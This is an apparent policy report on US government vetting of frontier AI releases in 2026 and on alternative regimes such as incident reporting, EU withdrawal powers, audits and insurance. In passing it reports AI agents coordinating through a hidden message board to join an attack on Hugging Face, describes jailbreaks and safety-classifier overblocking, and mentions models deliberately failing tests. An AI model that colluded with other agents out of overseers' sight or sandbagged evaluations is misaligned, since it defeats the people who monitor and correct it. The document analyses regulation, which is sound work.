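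The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (*Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Enterprise AI World).

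### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. Two White House offices asked it to stagger the release, and OpenAI began with 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and objected to making it "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

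CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and the models went on general release two days later. A White House official denied giving approval, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies.

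OpenAI also described its co-operation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position, according to Fortune (2026). Commentators doubted that it had much choice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat to every other developer. This is a reasonable inference about OpenAI's motives. Lutnick's use of the word "approve" is also hard to reconcile with the official position that nobody needs approval.

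### A framework that nobody outside could read

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary system. On 3 August, the White House announced that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies. The plan exempts open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

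The secrecy drew complaints from across the political spectrum. Protect Democracy, a legal group, sued to enforce a request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A week later, a coalition that included both Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity asked the president to publish it. The coalition accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture the regulator (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covered.

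At the end of September, the White House also reached an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, accept independent audits, and have a committee of each board review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It had no means of enforcement and didn't make release depend on anyone's approval.

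### Did the safeguards get stronger, or only broader?

Before it could bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to catch dangerous requests. The classifier stops the jailbreak in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The new classifier certainly blocks more requests of every kind. It also stops more attacks that use one known technique, but Anthropic published no figures on whether it stops other techniques or how many more harmless requests it blocks. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. So the change probably did little to keep information about these vulnerabilities from an attacker.

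Blocking more requests can make software less secure. In a hypothetical example, programmers send a million requests, 100 of which come from attackers. The old filter blocks 90 of the attackers' requests and 1% of the honest ones, or about 10,000. The new filter blocks 92 of the attackers' requests and 2% of the honest ones, or about 20,000. If enough of the additional 10,000 honest requests came from people trying to repair security flaws, the new filter does more harm than good. China's standard limits this problem with its third test, which checks whether a model answers questions it should. The American government has published nothing similar.

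Anthropic had already deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests before the government intervened. Officials made this overblocking somewhat worse by acting on a jailbreak that seems to have been minor. The company argued on 12 June that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", since nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. An authority that refused any model with a known jailbreak would push developers towards ever broader filters.

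Other changes were more clearly useful. Anthropic set up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock, invited outside researchers to submit them, and promised government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to score how serious a jailbreak is, according to:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
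- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack;
- how easily people can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first of these. If officials had agreed on a scale by June, they might have asked for a fix without taking the model away from everyone. The government's pressure probably sped up this work, though Anthropic had already been sharing models with government testers for nearly two years.

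OpenAI's automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards used the equivalent of running one A100 chip for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. OpenAI did this testing before the limited release and probably planned much of it before Anthropic's suspension. Nobody has shown that the review itself made GPT-5.6 safer, because neither OpenAI nor CAISI has said which problems, if any, the extra testing found and fixed.

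The suspension also directly harmed security. Mythos 5 was meant to help defenders find flaws before attackers did, and all of them lost access to it for two weeks. Attackers lost access to Fable 5 too, but they could do less with it because of its safeguards. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired as a result.

### Did developers and testers disclose less?

The suspension could discourage developers' business partners, as well as developers, from reporting dangers. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The next time Amazon's researchers find a jailbreak, they will know that reporting it could take a product away from Amazon's customers as well as Anthropic's.

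There is no sign yet that developers have acted on this incentive, though a dropped test would be hard to detect. Officials probably know more than they did before, because OpenAI published its safety tests of GPT-5.6 along with the preview, and Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to share its reports on misuse before publishing them.

The public did, however, lose information because of the government. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while they put the new order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. With CAISI's published report on DeepSeek, for example, outsiders could read what it tested, compare the results with other models, and object to the method.

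The most worrying example involves Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Telegraph later revealed that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release. The administration dropped this request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

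After taking charge of reviewing models, the US government told developers to withhold them from the British institute, another skilled tester, so fewer people were looking for dangers. This was the closest the American episode came to a backfire. The request was short-lived, and nobody has identified a danger that the institute would have caught. Government review also doesn't have to discourage outside tests, since a licensing law could require them. But a government that reviews models can come to treat them as national secrets, a risk that critics of licensing have mostly overlooked.

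### Users, open models and internal use

While Fable 5 was unavailable, its users could return to Anthropic's older models or try a competitor's. The suspension thus kept old models in use on a small scale. It is unclear whether this made those users less safe, because Anthropic considered Fable 5's safeguards the most effective it had ever released, but the older models were less capable of doing harm.

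RANE (2026), a firm that analyses political risk for businesses, warned that the American restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. But no one has shown how many people switched to a Chinese model because of the 19 days without Fable 5 or the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6. To find out, researchers would need usage figures from before, during and after the restrictions, and would have to check whether people who left came back.

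Unlike most licensing proposals, the White House plan seems to exempt any model whose weights the developer publishes. A developer whose model might fail the NSA's test could therefore avoid the test by publishing the weights, which is the more dangerous form of release. No developer is known to have done this. The leading closed models earn so much that their owners would lose far more by giving them away than by waiting 30 days.

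Anthropic's case did not match the critics' predictions about internal use, because the directive covered foreign employees and so restricted the model inside the company too. A licence for release alone would not do that. OpenAI's staff could presumably use GPT-5.6 throughout the 13 days between its limited and general release, but no figures show whether they used it more or whether OpenAI moved the spare computing power to research. A 30-day review may not lengthen the period of internal use if it runs alongside tests the developer would do anyway, but it adds the full 30 days if the developer submits the model only when it is otherwise ready.

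Government review may also lead customers to trust a model too much. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong", and customers could easily read that as a government endorsement of Fable 5 in general. The researchers had tested only how well the safeguards resist misuse. Nobody has measured whether users became less careful as a result.

### Could approval depend on political favour?

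Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when the directive arrived. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted the use of Anthropic's models in military work.

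The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August, a judge in California called one "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

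Several commentators suspected that the same quarrel lay behind the suspension of Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, which generally opposes the administration, accepts that the export controls may have been legitimate, but thinks the government's record and secrecy leave little reason to trust it. It warns that officials could give one party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a model when the president's family has invested in a competitor, though it does not report that either has happened.

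The evidence of favouritism in June is weak. Officials had a real jailbreak to point to, even if they overreacted to it. They also restricted OpenAI, which had a much better relationship with them, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic while the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court. OpenAI was treated more gently, with a request instead of an order, but it had shown officials its plans beforehand and hadn't yet released its model to the public. But nobody outside government can rule out favouritism. A developer that suspects it has been treated unfairly needs to know what standard it failed, and in June there was no standard. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS.

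Political approval could make AI less safe. A company that expects officials to reward loyalty will work on pleasing them instead of on safety, and a favoured company could get a dangerous model approved. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also fears that a government could use its control over releases to extract concessions, and cites China's power over what chatbots may say as a warning. In the United States, the concession might be to drop limits like those Anthropic defended in the Pentagon dispute, which it regarded as safety measures. The government would have had much more leverage in that dispute if it could also have blocked Anthropic's next release.

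A licensing law could make this abuse harder by requiring published standards, written reasons for a refusal and a right to appeal to a court, none of which existed in June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the test for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in independent research centres and publishing the criteria for trusted partners. Companies have also asked for clearer rules. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. But officials can deliberately misapply a written standard, and a permanent licensing power would give every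 future administration the leverage that this one had to improvise.

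## Do the alternatives to a licence create better incentives?

Other kinds of rules, like a licence, can reward a developer for doing less safety work. Fines, lawsuits and bad publicity also give a company reasons not to look for problems in its models. If Congress rejects licensing, it may well regulate frontier AI in some other way, so the critics' case depends partly on whether the alternatives create better incentives.

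### Published plans and incident reports

SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. No official has to approve a plan or a model. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, a developer in California must update its plan every year and publish a report before it releases or modifies a frontier model. It must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

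These laws barely delay safer models because developers don't have to wait for permission to release them. There is also no official approval for customers to misinterpret and no pass mark for developers to aim at, though developers can still choose to publish the results that make them look good.

A duty to publish bad news can discourage a developer from looking for it, but probably less than a licence can. In the earlier invented example, a developer skipped a test that cost $5 million and was worth $20 million on average, because the test had a 10% chance of causing a delay that would cost $500 million. If the developer only has to publish the finding, and loses $50 million of business as a result, the test costs $10 million on average and is worth running. The developer would have a financial reason to skip the test only if publishing the finding would cost more than $150 million.

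The wording of the duty can make this worse. About every three months, a large developer in California must send Cal OES, the state's emergency office, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally (quoted in Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such duties reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them badly, unless the law also sets a minimum. California's compulsory plans only partly provide that minimum, because developers write their own.

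### The first year in California

The incident rules didn't apply in their first big test, the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a hidden message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack. An official from California's emergency office told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

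Arnold and Llerena explain why. All three states define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official would need to know a lot about an incident to decide whether it met all those conditions, but the incident report is meant to supply that knowledge.

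OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that other developers then searched their own records and quickly found similar incidents that nobody had noticed or disclosed. OpenAI's report therefore led others to look harder for dangers, which a licence might not have done, because companies usually send applications to the authority in confidence. But the episode is poor evidence for the state laws, which didn't require the report. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

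Outsiders can also use a published plan to catch a company breaking its promises. In September, a watchdog, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had made a specific promise, so every developer has a reason to write a vague plan. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding standards, but it is right that a law that enforces only a company's own promises can't stop the company from making weaker ones.

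Scott Singer and colleagues reviewed California's approach for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026). They see SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. A year after it passed, they still want California to get better at evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. AEI also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Even if both are right, the law may have done little so far. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

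### Powers to act after release

The EU lets a developer release a model first and gives regulators strong powers to intervene afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

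The Commission can also change the threshold for the most heavily regulated models as training becomes more efficient, whereas California is only required to reconsider its definitions every year, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The Commission's power makes it harder for a developer to stay permanently below an outdated threshold.

The threat of withdrawal can encourage testing. Suppose an undiscovered danger in the invented example would also lead to a forced withdrawal costing $300 million. Finding it before release is then worth 10% of $500 million, or $50 million, instead of $20 million. Powers to force a withdrawal also apply to both old and new models, so they don't protect a dangerous product just because it was on sale first.

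But the developer gains from testing only if it expects the danger to be discovered. The Commission can demand a company's internal test results, so a manager might still prefer that nobody run the test. A developer might also release a model quickly and win so many users that withdrawing it becomes unpopular. Customer complaints led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o within days. Officials who withdrew a popular model would face similar complaints.

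The amount of proof an authority needs before it can act also matters. Under the old American chemicals law, the EPA needed evidence of a risk before it could demand the tests that would provide that evidence. European AI regulators are better placed, because developers of the most powerful models must test them and document the results without waiting for an order. As of early December 2026, the European Commission's first formal investigations were expected but had not begun, so nobody yet knows how developers will respond to these powers.

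### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply the rules to companies that spend heavily on frontier AI, whatever models they build. Their example is a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development last year or plans to this year. Covered companies might only have to disclose information, or might face inspections as strict as those at a nuclear plant. A licensing law could use the same spending threshold, so the proposal is more an alternative to compute thresholds than to approval before release.

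Ball and Ramakrishnan think training computation is becoming a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, but SB 1047, a California bill vetoed that month, would almost certainly not have covered it. Training computation is also hard to measure. A developer might use one model to write the training data for another, or restart a failed training run halfway through, and lawyers could argue about whether to include the extra computation.

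Their approach deals well with two of the critics' mechanisms. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, including those it only uses internally, and would report big decisions in between. It would therefore gain nothing by calling a new model an update or keeping it in-house. The trigger is also safer than one based on danger itself, such as a rule that applies only once a company finds that its model can help make weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would create "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating.

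A company could try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that it would be obvious if one of the few frontier developers tried this. Spending less than $1 billion would be even harder for a company that wants to remain at the frontier.

The approach is weaker against dangerous models from smaller companies. A laboratory, perhaps abroad, could publish a strong open-weight model without spending $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in defences, including the use of frontier models to protect critical infrastructure. A spending test would at least catch a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything, which a revenue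 test, such as the $500 million threshold in Illinois's audit rule, would miss.

### Private auditors under public supervision

Governments struggle to hire enough AI experts, so several proposals would let private bodies do the checking. Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise private organisations to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a commentary on the plan, notes that the private bodies would face few restrictions on how they worked beyond government oversight, including periodic reviews of their own licences.

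Auditors can learn new tests faster than an agency can write rules, and different auditors could try different methods. But if developers choose their auditor, they have a reason to choose a lenient one. Ball's plan would also protect developers from lawsuits over customer misuse, so they would have less to lose if someone used a model to make a weapon, which is one of the main dangers licensing is supposed to prevent.

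OpenAI's break-in shows how a company can limit even a capable outside investigator. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the incident with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

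Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor will check whether the company followed its own standards. These audits should expose companies that break their commitments, but they also give developers another reason to commit to very little.

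There is good evidence that changing who picks and pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in which they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditing an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke, because nobody has a reliable reading to compare with the auditor's, but lawmakers could choose and pay auditors in the same way.

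Some officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation, in which frontier developers would write and enforce binding rules under an agency's supervision. Lawfare argues that careful design can address the two usual objections, which are that the industry will control such a body and that its rules will stifle companies. Large developers could also write rules that favour them over smaller competitors.

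### Lawsuits and compulsory insurance

Instead of a licence, lawmakers could rely on liability and require developers to carry insurance, so that a victim can collect even if the company goes bankrupt. If insurers charge careless developers more, those developers have a reason to take more care before anyone is hurt.

Risk-based insurance has worked for underground fuel tanks. A state fund in Michigan used to pay for cleaning up leaks, and its charges depended little on how likely a tank was to leak. When owners had to buy private insurance instead, costly leaks became more than 20% less common, according to a 2011 study by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White. Insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, so owners closed or replaced them, whereas grandfathering encourages owners to keep them.

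Insurers could use the many past leaks to set their prices, but they have no record of AI catastrophes. The United States has partly solved this problem for nuclear accidents. Each reactor site must have $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors share the rest, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant. Frontier developers could share the cost of a disaster in a similar way, but if their total liability were capped, they would still pay only part of the cost of the worst disasters.

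Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested making developers pay for near misses. If a minor incident had a 1% chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster, a court might award $1 billion in punitive damages against the developer. This could make developers take rare disasters seriously before one happens. But it would also give them a strong reason to hide near misses, and juries would have to estimate probabilities that experts dispute. Liability works best alongside safety rules, as Shavell's model suggests, and is a poor replacement for them where the harm is enormous or hard to trace.

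### The same weaknesses in different rules

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and finds many of the same problems in all four. Regulators must decide which models to cover and which updates create new duties, and they have too few experts to enforce these decisions. A disclosure rule that requires a lot of paperwork for every release can delay repairs, much as a licence can. If registration depends on test scores, a developer might secretly make its model fail the tests while the model keeps its abilities.

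Somebody also has to check what companies report. The American government long ago stopped checking food labels by random sampling, and in 1994 its own auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. If a law made AI developers publish safety results, the accuracy of those results could likewise depend largely on the developers.

Guha and colleagues point out that mandatory disclosure of test results can work like an audit, and that an audit the government must review before release can work like a licence. Critics who prefer audits to licensing therefore need to say what happens when a model fails an audit.

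Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of this work, comes close to the critics' central claim when it warns that a licence could, at worst, reduce public safety by burdening smaller organisations and obstructing useful safety research. But it adds that many of its concerns about licensing also apply to the other three approaches. Guha and colleagues recommend starting with reports of harmful incidents and independent audits, because these require less government expertise. They also ask whether AI is always the right thing to regulate. To prevent biological attacks, for example, inspecting the laboratories that make dangerous genetic material might achieve more than licensing chatbots.

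### Who would control the regulator?

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court made it much harder to protect an AI regulator from political pressure. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of such agencies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The decision overruled a 1935 precedent and lets a president dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, though the Court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence in a separate case that day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

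Congress can still create a commission to license AI models, but it probably can't stop a president from firing commissioners who refuse to approve a friend's model or block an opponent's. The ruling changes little for the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts, which would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, where the president already controls the leadership. But it removes an obvious way to protect that regulator from political interference.

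Federal alternatives have the same problem. Under a licence, a president hostile to a company can keep its model off the market by having officials do nothing. If officials instead had the power to withdraw models, the same inaction would let a president friendly to the company leave a dangerous model on sale. Published standards and appeals to the courts would help in both cases, though a developer is more likely to challenge an unfair refusal than an unfair approval. As long as Congress leaves them in place, state laws and lawsuits have the advantage that state attorneys general and juries don't answer to the president.

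### Harm that nobody can undo

Supporters of licensing can accept most of these comparisons and still object that the alternatives act too late. Suppose a model that runs only on its developer's computers causes harm at a steady rate and would otherwise stay in use for six months. An authority that withdraws it after one month prevents five-sixths of the harm. If the developer has published the weights, withdrawal prevents almost none of the harm, because people keep their copies. Withdrawal after a month also can't prevent a disaster that happens in the first week.

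Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the state's first AI safety bill, compared AI to national security in an interview with Mission Local. He argued that governments respond better to attacks because they plan their response beforehand. Matias and Zhang give a reason to take the danger from open-weight models seriously. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads, and reporting an incident would not allow anyone to recall those models.

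This is a strong argument for checking some releases in advance, especially open-weight ones with dangerous abilities. It is much weaker for ordinary mistakes, which a company can usually fix on its own servers. It also doesn't favour a licence over every alternative. An audit can be compulsory before release, and a company-based rule can restrict internal use, which a release licence doesn't cover. But if either can block a release, it works much like a licence and can create some of the same bad incentives.

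The table gives a rough judgement of how much each approach would encourage the five responses that critics fear from licensing. It assumes that a licence requires some safety tests but can't cover every danger.

| Approach | Gaming tests | Avoiding bad news | Keeping older models | Moving out of reach | Taking less care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | High | High for dangers outside the required tests | High if reviews are slow | Medium, mainly through internal use | Medium, or high if approval blocks lawsuits |
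| Published plans and incident reports | Low | Medium, or high without minimum tests | Low | Low | Low |
| Powers after release | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Company-based reporting | Low | Medium | Low | Low at the frontier, high for smaller companies | Low |
| Supervised private auditors | High if developers choose the auditor | Medium | Medium if audits must come first | Medium | High if certificates block lawsuits |
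| Liability with insurance | Low | High where harm is hard to trace | Low | Medium | Low if insurers price risk well |
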